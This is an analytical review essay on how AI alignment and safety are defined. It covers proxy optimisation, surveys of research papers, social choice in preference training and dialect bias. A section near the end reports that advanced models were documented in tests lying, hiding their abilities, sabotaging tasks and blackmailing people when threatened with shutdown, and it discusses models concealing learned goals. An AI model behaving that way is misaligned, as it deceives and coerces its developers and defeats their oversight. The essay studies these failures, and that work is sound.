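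This reply is weak because an official who orders the wrong test has misunderstood a word, and clearer labels would solve the problem without any conflict between ideals. Anyone who thinks conflicts are common also bears an equal burden of proof, and Jha and colleagues claim only that they occur in some cases. They explain conceptually how a conflict could arise and leave its size to be measured, for example by checking how often methods that reduce hallucinations also increase the abilities a scheming model would need. Developers could ignore a tiny increase, but if it were large, they would face a hard choice every time they made a model more truthful.

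Jha and colleagues also conclude that no single ideal of alignment can unite the three, just as nothing can be both red all over and green all over. This does not follow, because competing ideals can be parts of one aim. A hospital wants short waits and thorough examinations. Longer examinations make waits longer, but both goals are part of good care, and managers weigh them against each other. Similarly, someone could aim for the least harm overall and treat the three ideals as parts of that aim.

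### How precisely researchers say what they mean

The ambiguity would matter little if researchers always stated which ideal they had in mind. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) checked how well one research community does this. They use "sociotechnical alignment" for work on whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable, and they want each paper to state what its authors are aligning, to what and for whom.

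Dönmez and Falenska began with 37,260 entries published between 2022 and August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computers and language. A program kept the papers with English abstracts that matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences", which left 1,089. The researchers then grouped these by topic and dropped groups that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or writing code. Three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged that 497 were about alignment. Of those, 291 had a social side, and 281 of the 291 dealt only with text.

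The students' task was hard. Their agreement on whether a paper was about alignment at all averaged 0.55, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.80 on the next batch.

The students also labelled each paper's target, meaning the behaviour its authors wanted from the model, and could give a paper several labels. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers, about a quarter of the total. Safety came next with 62, followed by cultural alignment with 33, social and demographic factors with 32, and personalisation with 31. Only 19 papers were labelled as targeting bias and fairness. Dönmez and Falenska describe target populations as "frequently underdefined", but do not report how many papers fail to say whose values or preferences matter.

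This vagueness affects what a result means. Many of the papers use raters' choices between answers as a stand-in for social preferences, without explaining the values or norms behind those choices. Papers on safety often take their definition of a harmful request from an existing data set and do not check whether it suits people elsewhere. A model that passes these tests may therefore be aligned with an undescribed group of raters.

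The students read only titles and abstracts, so some of the 69 papers may state their target later in the text. "Bias" and "fairness" were not among the keywords, so the low count for bias is a poor measure of how much research on bias exists. A separate computer sorting of the same 281 abstracts put 45 in a group about bias, truthfulness and stereotypes. The review covers only English-language work from one research community, which publishes little on takeover.

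### The case for a broad definition of AI safety

People disagree about which harms "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest answer in common use, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work to reduce bias, loss of privacy or economic harm from AI therefore belongs to the field as fully as work to prevent an engineered epidemic.

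Many safety researchers would agree with that definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that researchers and organisations often work with a narrower one. Some reserve the term "AI safety" for preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that developed methods such as the hazard analysis used on the hospital chatbot. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept would serve people best, regardless of how the term is used now, and they set two tests for it.

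One test of a definition of AI safety is whether it explains why typical safety projects belong together. Philosophical arguments about whether machines would seek power have little in common with software that spots unusual inputs, except that both aim to prevent harm. A definition limited to catastrophe does poorly on this test because many of the field's central methods have no special connection to catastrophe. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, applies to today's chatbots as much as to any future system. A definition limited to engineering would leave out the philosophical arguments, as well as proposals to license powerful models.

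The other test is whether the concept helps to reduce harm. A field organised around the Safety Conception would rank projects by how much harm they could prevent, while one organised around catastrophe would pass over work on present harms before anyone had compared its merits. In the second field, two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also fear that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

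They respond to the worry that catastrophic risk would lose priority by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. Work on catastrophe would still come first in a broad field if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it does not. They recommend that both kinds of research appear at the same conferences and that companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the broad field would fund projects on merit. A real broad field might fund fashionable work, or favour harms that are easy to count. They also write as if work outside AI safety would go undone, although AI ethics already has its own conferences and researchers. Their first test is stronger, because it depends on the research that people in the field actually do.

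Even this definition leaves out much of what sociotechnical critics care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the charge that it is trivial by listing work that does not aim to reduce harm, including work on justice for people AI has already harmed and work, such as Lazar's, on who may legitimately hold power. If a welfare office used an accurate and harmless model that nobody had authorised, the objection would concern legitimacy rather than safety.

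### How the definition changes the count

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also takes a broad view of AI safety, but bases it on a review of published research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

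A review of AI safety research searched two large databases of scholarly papers for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and closed the search on 1 November 2023. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added another 117. The review excluded papers that did not focus on AI, showed no clear concern with making AI safe or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

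Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail on corrupted images. Next came lack of monitoring, which includes research on opaque models, and then badly specified systems. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as systems tampering with their own reward signal or resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and software safe.

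The review shows that researchers who never mention extinction do a great deal of work on making AI reliable. It is poor evidence of how much work on existential risk exists, because it left out most preprints and the online forums where much of that work appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The topics it covers are also mostly technical. Privacy appears under monitoring and specification, but neither discrimination nor job loss is one of the eight types.

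Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, show how much the amount of research counted as safety depends on the definition. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They want safety to include racial harm, but deliberately used leading developers' narrower definition, which centres on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put general robustness, the main concern of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest group, in a separate class. Only 2,182 papers, about 3 per cent, counted as safety research.

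Even among these papers, few were directly about catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, made up 72 per cent. Scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy models, tests of dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper a single main topic from its title and abstract, so the 1.3 per cent excludes interpretability research motivated by fear of a takeover. The count still supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that most of the field's tools are not specific to catastrophe.

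### The case for a narrow definition

A definition can also be too broad to be useful. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, defines safety broadly as the absence of harm to people or the environment, but raises the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Exhaust fumes kill people, yet a buyer who asks whether a car is safe wants to know about brakes and crashes. If every harm counts, a government that funds "AI safety" might be paying for a study of wages or for a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead limits safety to unintended harm, which leaves out a criminal's deliberate use of a chatbot.

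Different harms also call for different methods, since researchers can document present harms case by case but must study the risk of a takeover before one happens. Silva and Oduro found that 38 per cent of safety papers examined the inside of a model, compared with 2 per cent of ethics papers, while about 1 per cent of safety papers and 10 per cent of ethics papers included studies with people. Supporters of the sociotechnical view would call the lack of studies with people a fault in safety research, and they have a good case for products already in use. It is harder to say which people researchers should study to learn whether a future model would conceal its goals.

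The best reason to keep the field narrow is that it protects work nobody else has much incentive to do. People who lose a job or are refused a loan because of AI can complain, sue and vote now, though often without success, while the victims of a future catastrophe cannot. If the field were responsible for every harm, it might gradually move its staff to the harms that draw the most complaints, even if the neglected risk were worse.

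The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a related worry that if companies used alignment methods mainly to make chatbots cautious and inoffensive, people annoyed by those chatbots might turn against the whole idea of alignment. Casper quotes this concern on the Effective Altruism Forum and agrees with it, but denies that work on existential safety is separate from work on nearer problems. These positions are compatible, since a researcher can use the term narrowly and still learn from people whose work it doesn't cover.

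A narrow field makes sense only if somebody else deals with the harms it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues gave this division of labour as their reason for omitting bias from their second report. The fields also have to share findings, but in *Mind the Gap!*, a study of who writes papers with whom, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found the two communities largely separate.

Britain has tried both definitions. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which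 others were dealing with. The new remit included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, so it was not limited to catastrophe. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had always been on security, according to Fortune (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned".

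Companies' definitions also matter because they determine which findings a developer must act on. Silva and Oduro report that the safety frameworks of leading developers mostly set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyber-attacks and for loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA is an exception, with a mandatory ethics review for "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Most of the other frameworks would not require a developer to restrict a model after learning that it rejected Black job applicants more often than equally qualified white ones.

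## The argument that misalignment and social harm share a cause

Lazar and Nelson's claim needs an argument that works however people define alignment. The best-developed one comes from technical alignment research itself. At the Stanford workshop in 2023, as Valenzuela and Harding record, Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that a formal result about badly specified objectives is also a reason to give more people a part in developing and deploying AI. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

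1. Developers optimise AI systems for proxy objectives that omit things people value.
2. Resources are limited, so gains in what the proxy measures come partly at the expense of what it leaves out.
3. Strong optimisation drives the unmeasured things towards their minimum.
4. Harms to third parties and to excluded groups are often unmeasured.

According to this argument, alignment requires knowing whom a system affects and what those people value, which is a question about society. If it is correct, the same cause explains how a future machine could ruin the world by pursuing the wrong goal and how a present-day algorithm hurts people its owner never thought about.

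### The theorem

The mathematics comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. A list of attributes describes the world, and the human always prefers more of each. A physical constraint rules out unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a minimum value. The human can tell the robot about only some of the attributes. The robot's score depends only on these attributes and rises with each of them, and the robot keeps raising the score as far as the constraint allows.

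The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That final state might still be better than the one the human started with. The main theorem identifies when it will be worse. Write $U(s)$ for the true value of a state $s$, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the condition that $s$ is physically possible. The theorem requires that for every level of value $u$, the set

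$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, for any level of value, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring the world down to that level or below it, provided that some ignored attribute has a low enough floor. This happens whichever attributes the human lists and whatever method the robot uses.

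The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if each attribute brings less and less benefit for its cost as it increases, and if the attributes contribute separately to both value and cost. They illustrate the result with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can put only two of these into the objective. With every possible pair, value rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

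### Twelve hours of nursing

A small example shows how the decline happens. Suppose a hospital has 12 hours of nursing time a day to divide among urgent cases ($a$), routine appointments ($b$) and a telephone advice line ($c$). The true value of a schedule is

$$\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$$

The logarithms make the first hour given to a service worth more than the tenth. Scheduling software is scored only on $\ln a + \ln b$, because nobody records the telephone line's results. Each service starts with two hours, leaving six idle.

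| Urgent | Routine | Telephone | Software's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

At first the software does a lot of good by using the idle hours. Once those are gone, it can raise its score only by taking time from the telephone line. At (5, 5, 2), moving a little time from the line to urgent cases adds value at a rate of 0.2 per hour but loses it at 0.5 per hour, and the rate of loss grows as the line gets less time. When the line has less than about 14 minutes a day, the hospital is worse off than before it bought the software, even though the score has kept rising. The best schedule gives each service four hours, but the software ranks (5, 5, 2) above it.

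Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective does not mention. In the hospital, this would freeze the telephone line at two hours and end the process at a value of 3.91. The other is for people to revise the objective regularly to include the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the remedies leads to the best outcome. For example, after reaching (5, 5, 2), managers could fix routine appointments at five hours and have the software balance the other two services, which gives (3.5, 5, 3.5) and a value of 4.11. A few more rounds bring the schedule close to (4, 4, 4).

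Revising the objective depends on somebody noticing that an extra hour is now best spent on the telephone line. The software's data will not show this, but the people who call the line could point it out.

### When each good matters to a different person

In his workshop talk, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to several people who each value a different thing, instead of one person who values several things. If the system ignores what one of them cares about, that person eventually ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits.

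Suppose that some of the hospital's patients rely only on the telephone line because they cannot travel. The value of the schedule to them is $\ln c$, which starts at 0.69, reaches zero when the line is down to one hour and falls to −4.61 at the end. They are worse off as soon as the line has less than two hours, even while the hospital's total value is well above its starting level. So even managers who could see the true total would learn of the harm to these patients late.

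This version needs weaker assumptions. The theorem requires a very low floor to show that total value eventually collapses, but showing that the callers lose only requires that the software takes their hours, which the simpler result about floors covers.

But it also weakens the motive for fixing the problem. In the original version, the person who wrote the objective suffers from its gaps and will want to repair them. In the second, the patients who count end up with almost six hours each, so a manager who cares only about them has no reason to complain.

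### Direct and social alignment

Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, because an employer who delegates work can rarely write a contract that covers every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a robot's objective as an incomplete contract, with gaps that better engineering cannot entirely remove. Human employees fill many of the gaps in their contracts because they know which actions their community regards as wrong and weigh that against taking them. The paper concludes that AI systems will need some technical means of doing the same.

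In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two problems that are often both called "alignment". Direct alignment means that a system pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others. Social alignment means that it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects, including those who bear the externalities that direct alignment ignores.

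They give the example of Ted, who builds software to screen job applications and removes race from the data to avoid bias. The software infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark runs a recommender much like the one in Jha and colleagues' example, and keeps running it after learning that it is making users more polarised. His system is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

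Ted needs better methods of making his system do what he wants, and he will use them once he has them. Mark's system already does what he wants, so better methods would not make it any better for the public. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to governance for social alignment: compulsory impact assessments, bans on the worst uses, taxes on activities that do moderate harm, and pressure from colleagues and customers. They do not want to eliminate every externality, because a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having if its benefits are large enough and somebody has weighed the losses.

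Social alignment is also difficult because a society, unlike Ted, may have no consistent set of goals. Suppose three voters rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so there is no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings avoids every such problem unless it lets one person dictate the result. Korinek and Balwit respond that people still agree on many important comparisons, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them, and they call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts those. Where people disagree, even perfect knowledge of what everyone values will not determine what the system should do, so somebody must have the authority to decide.

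### What solving alignment would leave unsolved

In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger applies the economics of externalities to the worst outcomes. Safety is expensive, and a company that keeps people in charge of important decisions may spend weeks discussing a result that an AI system could act on in milliseconds. Its rivals may not wait. Safety from extinction is also a common good that benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it, so each company has too little reason to provide it.

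Krueger gives the example of a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The developer's own risk of dying is one in a million, which many people would accept for far less money.

Partial progress on alignment could make matters worse, according to an argument that Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. A somewhat better aligned one does valuable work most of the time, so companies have a strong incentive to deploy it before anyone understands it well enough to trust it. Even complete success would not be enough to prevent harm. If powerful systems obey their developers, a few people gain enormous power, and if they obey their users, many people can suddenly exploit weaknesses in laws and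 institutions that nobody was clever enough to exploit before.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues more generally that no technical result in AI safety is safe in every social setting. An obedient model will obey someone who is building an unsafe system. Methods for understanding a model's internals help developers build stronger models faster, and a truthful model will give truthful answers to people with dangerous plans. Critch concludes that researchers who want to help humanity must think about who will use their ideas and how.

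This claim is hard to dispute as a statement about guarantees, but it is less useful for choosing what to work on. A reliable way to stop models from deceiving their developers would help bad developers too, yet it could still make a catastrophe much less likely overall. To judge whether it would, a researcher needs some idea of who will use the method, but a rough idea may be enough.

Neither Krueger nor Critch relies on the theorem about proxies. Their arguments would apply even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, so they support the sociotechnical view independently. They show that society has to be organised to use alignment well, but not that an engineer needs social science to align a model with its operator, which is what the argument from proxies is supposed to add.

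### Testing the premises about proxies and resources

The premise that developers optimise for proxies is well supported. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives familiar examples of proxies: schools measure test scores because education is hard to measure, and people who care about their health count steps. For chatbots, Lambert points out that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

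A proxy can be wrong without doing any damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. This error doesn't change how the answers rank, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one.

Even a proxy that leaves nothing out can do great damage. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that include everything people value but trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant whose owners value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both would still lead the system to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

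The same thing can happen in the hospital if the software now counts the telephone line but gives it one hundredth of the weight of the other services. It will allot the line less than four minutes a day, and the true value of the schedule will be 0.76, down from 2.08 at the start. Consulting the callers would achieve little if the managers then gave their answers almost no weight. This strengthens the case for treating alignment as a social question, because choosing the weights means choosing whose interests matter and how much. The premise about omission is also too narrow, because the software can include a service and still neglect it.

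The premise about limited resources is weaker. Valenzuela and Harding report that members of the workshop audience noted that the theorem treats its attributes as independent of one another, and that without this assumption the conclusion might be avoidable. In practice, improving one thing often improves another. Suppose routine appointments also help the callers, because patients tell housebound neighbours what the nurse advised. If each hour of appointments does callers as much good as a quarter of an hour on the telephone, they begin with the equivalent of 2.5 hours and end with 1.5 once the line closes, so they still lose, but much less. If it does them more good than half an hour on the telephone, they end up better off than they started.

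The hospital's managers cannot tell from the theorem which of these cases they are in, so they would have to find out how callers get their advice. The objection therefore undermines the prediction of harm, but there is still good reason to study the people who might be harmed.

### How far optimisation goes

The premise that optimisation drives unmeasured things to their minimum has been proved for the model. The proof covers the end of the process and does not establish how long it takes to get there. A real system may stop early, or the minimum may be high enough to prevent disaster. If a regulation guaranteed the telephone line one hour a day, the software could do no worse than (5.5, 5.5, 1), where the total of 3.41 is still well above the starting value. A guarantee of two hours would protect the callers completely. Either rule would work without changing the software's objective.

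Experiments and theory since then have found more than one pattern. In the familiar case, which Lambert calls over-optimisation, performance on the true goal improves and then gets worse as the proxy score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites later research that identified three other patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that stronger optimisation does not always give people less of what they want, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. This is a reason to test a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face in use, since a good correlation with the true goal beforehand is weak evidence that the proxy will remain reliable.

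The effect of a proxy also depends on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a suitable proxy can make the world better than it is now. The hospital software likewise did good until it ran out of idle hours. The theorem is therefore compatible with evidence that today's systems are useful and with evidence that they do harm, but neither kind of evidence shows how close the systems are to the point where the gains turn into losses.

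An ordinary proxy failure is also different from a machine seizing power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) considers the common argument that companies will deploy misaligned systems that will disempower humanity. A system is usually called misaligned if some of its goals are undesirable, but many undesirable goals don't involve a takeover. The argument works only if systems care far too little about whether they disempower people, which is a much stronger assumption. A recommender that neglects its users' well-being is weak evidence about whether a future system would have that fault.

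### One form, several remedies

The fourth premise, that harms to third parties and excluded groups often go unmeasured, is an empirical claim that the theorem cannot establish. It is plausible wherever an operator pays to collect data and gains nothing by recording harm to strangers. But Mark measured the polarisation and ignored it. His recommender's objective omitted something people value because he preferred to leave it out, so telling him more about those people would change nothing. He lacked a reason to act, a problem researchers have also studied in experiments on models competing for audiences.

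Two failures can thus have the same mathematical form but need different remedies. Ted needs a technical correction, while Mark needs a tax, a law or a lawsuit. Some technical measures would help in both cases without anyone working out who is affected. Cross and colleagues recommend research on "quantilizers", systems that pick an action from among the best few per cent instead of the single best. These give up some performance to limit the damage from a bad objective, and Mark would have to be willing to accept that loss.

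Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, seek a remedy that would cover the technical and social parts together. They want to design rules under which systems that pursue their own goals produce the result society wants. In their example, two greedy agents divide a cake. If the agent that cuts it must let the other choose first, it will cut equal pieces, because it expects the other to take any larger piece. The rule produces a fair division even though neither agent cares about fairness. The example also shows the limits of the idea, since someone had to choose equal division as the aim, and a third person not mentioned in the rule would get no cake.

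In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) denies more directly that misalignment has a single cause and identifies three. The objective may be wrong, the people in charge may lack information about what the system is doing, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Each can occur without the other two. A system with a perfect objective can fail because nobody can check its outputs, and one that is accurate and transparent can still serve the wrong people. The three problems also make one another worse. When police forces train software on biased arrest records, the records are a poor proxy for crime, they conceal what happened on the streets, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct them.

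LaCroix nevertheless concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, in which institutions must keep deciding how much misalignment is acceptable and for whom. So the sociotechnical view can hold without the claim of a common cause. It then rests on the claim that several separate causes operate in the same systems and make each other worse.

### Deception and other failures that leave nobody out

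Some of the failures that most worry alignment researchers are hard to describe as neglect of anyone's interests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that over the past year researchers have documented advanced models lying, hiding their abilities, sabotaging tasks and blackmailing people in simulated scenarios. Many of these cases come from tests that deliberately gave a model conflicting instructions or threatened to shut it down, so they show what models can do under pressure more than what they usually do. The person deceived is often the developer, whose wishes the objective was supposed to express.

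Defenders of the argument can reply that deception may itself come from a bad proxy. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists deceptive and manipulative language among the problems that could arise when a designer accidentally specifies the wrong objective. If raters reward answers that sound right and cannot spot the false ones, training will favour convincing falsehoods. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar in current models, where the apparent quality of their work seems to be improving faster than its actual quality, especially on tasks that are hard to check.

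This reply defends the first premise, since people value truth and the raters failed to measure it, but it does not defend the fourth. The victim is the customer who relied on the work, and the developer already knows that customers want true answers, so asking more groups of people what they value would help much less than finding a better way to check the answers.

Other failures do not fit even the first premise well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that receives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. In the paper's main example, a system that maximises its average reward stays in the intermediate state permanently, like someone who saves for retirement and never retires. The reward covers the real goal too, so the error is rewarding the means as well. Cross and colleagues describe a railway controller whose scoring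 matches its designers' preferences for three of the four ways to set two switches, but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Everyone involved already knows that crashes are bad, so a survey of passengers would not have found the fault.

The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues the objective it receives. It would not apply to a model that learned a different goal in training and concealed it, however complete the objective it was given. Developers who knew who would suffer from such a model would understand what was at stake, but they would have to examine the model to discover the hidden goal.

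## Bias: whose judgments training builds in

Bias is the social harm that best fits the argument from proxies, because a reward model's scores depend heavily on who the raters are. But "bias" covers three different faults, and not all of them come from the choice of raters.

A model can absorb prejudice from its training text. Preference training can add more if raters mark answers down for reasons unrelated to quality. It can also hide prejudice by teaching the model to avoid offensive statements without removing the associations behind them. Even if nothing in its answers is prejudiced, a model can work worse for some people, for example by making more arithmetic mistakes when the question is in dialect.

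Researchers have examined all of these for African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Little text in the dialect reaches the models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found it in as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training sets. Automatic filters for low-quality and toxic text disproportionately remove text in the dialect.

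### The developer's choices in preference training

The developer chooses which answers raters compare. If both answers are in standard English, raters can't express a preference for one in dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined RewardBench, a collection of preference data for testing reward models, and found few features of African American English in it.

The developer also chooses the raters, and Mire and colleagues note that outsiders know little about them for most preference data. People who do not speak the dialect often perceive it as obscene or offensive, so a rater who does not speak it and has to pick the less offensive answer could mark it down unintentionally.

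Raters also need instructions. *Desired behaviors*, a study of the ethics of machine learning, traces the usual instructions to a 2021 paper whose authors chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the list with small changes. These words are so broad that each rater has to decide whether slang is harmless or a blunt answer is helpful. Detailed rules would shift some of those decisions to whoever writes the rules.

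The developer then combines everyone's choices into one score per answer. This can erase a minority's judgments even if the developer recruited its members carefully.

### How a single score loses twenty raters

Suppose a user writes in African American English and asks for a short birthday toast. Answer A is in standard English, and answer B is in the user's own style. Of 100 raters, 80 prefer A. The 20 who prefer B are the ones who speak the dialect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores that best fit these choices satisfy

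$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{80}{20} \approx 1.39$$

The reward model would learn the same gap from 100 identical raters who each picked A four times out of five, so the scores don't show that 20 people consistently disagreed.

The final step of training can widen the gap. Developers normally penalise the language model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty and $P_0$ is the probability of an answer before this step, training aims for

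$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

If the two answers start out equally likely, a model trained with a penalty of 1 gives A 80 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it gives A 94 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 it gives B less than once in a million answers. Even a penalty of 1 does little for the 20 raters who prefer B, because the model would give B to a random fifth of users rather than to the people who want it.

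*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the loss of rare but important preferences "minority erasure". The 20 are in the position of the excluded person in Hadfield-Menell's reading of the theorem, except that the developer asked them.

Counting choices also leaves out how much people care. The 80 might barely notice the difference while the 20 found A condescending, and the data would look the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on the resulting loss. Suppose each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and people choose more consistently when the difference in value is larger. A number $\beta$ measures how sharply their choices respond. With enough data and a weak enough penalty, preference training settles on one winning answer, and the best available answer has an average value at most

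$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times the winner's. For $\beta = 1$ this is 1.17, so little is lost. For $\beta = 10$ it is 25. Decisive raters make the guarantee weaker, because someone who picks A every time may care a little or a lot.

When there are more than two answers, the majority can lose as well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, under idealised conditions, fitting a single reward ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that counts how often voters rank each option above another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. The majority prefers blue, but red wins seven of these comparisons and blue wins six, so training would favour red.

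That result is defensible, since nobody ranks red last. But preferring it to the majority's choice means preferring one voting rule to another, and developers can do so without realising it. Which rule the training follows may even depend on how they collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that preference training does follow the majority on each pair of answers if a single person judges each comparison.

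Research on pluralistic alignment looks for ways to respect such disagreements instead of averaging them away. Among the methods that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists are personalisation and MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. Suppose the toast has a third version, C, in mostly standard English with some of the user's own phrases, and the two groups value the answers like this:

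| Answer | Value to each of the 80 | Value to each of the 20 | Average | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.7 |

Averaging picks A by a narrow margin, while MaxMin picks C. But MaxMin requires somebody to decide which groups count, and a group with extreme demands could leave everyone else worse off. Personalisation could give each user the version they prefer, but unless the system asked, it would have to guess their preference from their language.

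### The dialect study of 2024

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed that such guesses can be racist. The researchers adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistics experiment in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like, and measured how probable the model made words such as "lazy" or "brilliant". The sentences never mentioned race, so any difference had to come from the dialect. They also tried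 tweets that did not match in meaning, which is closer to ordinary use. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and separately asked the models about African Americans explicitly.

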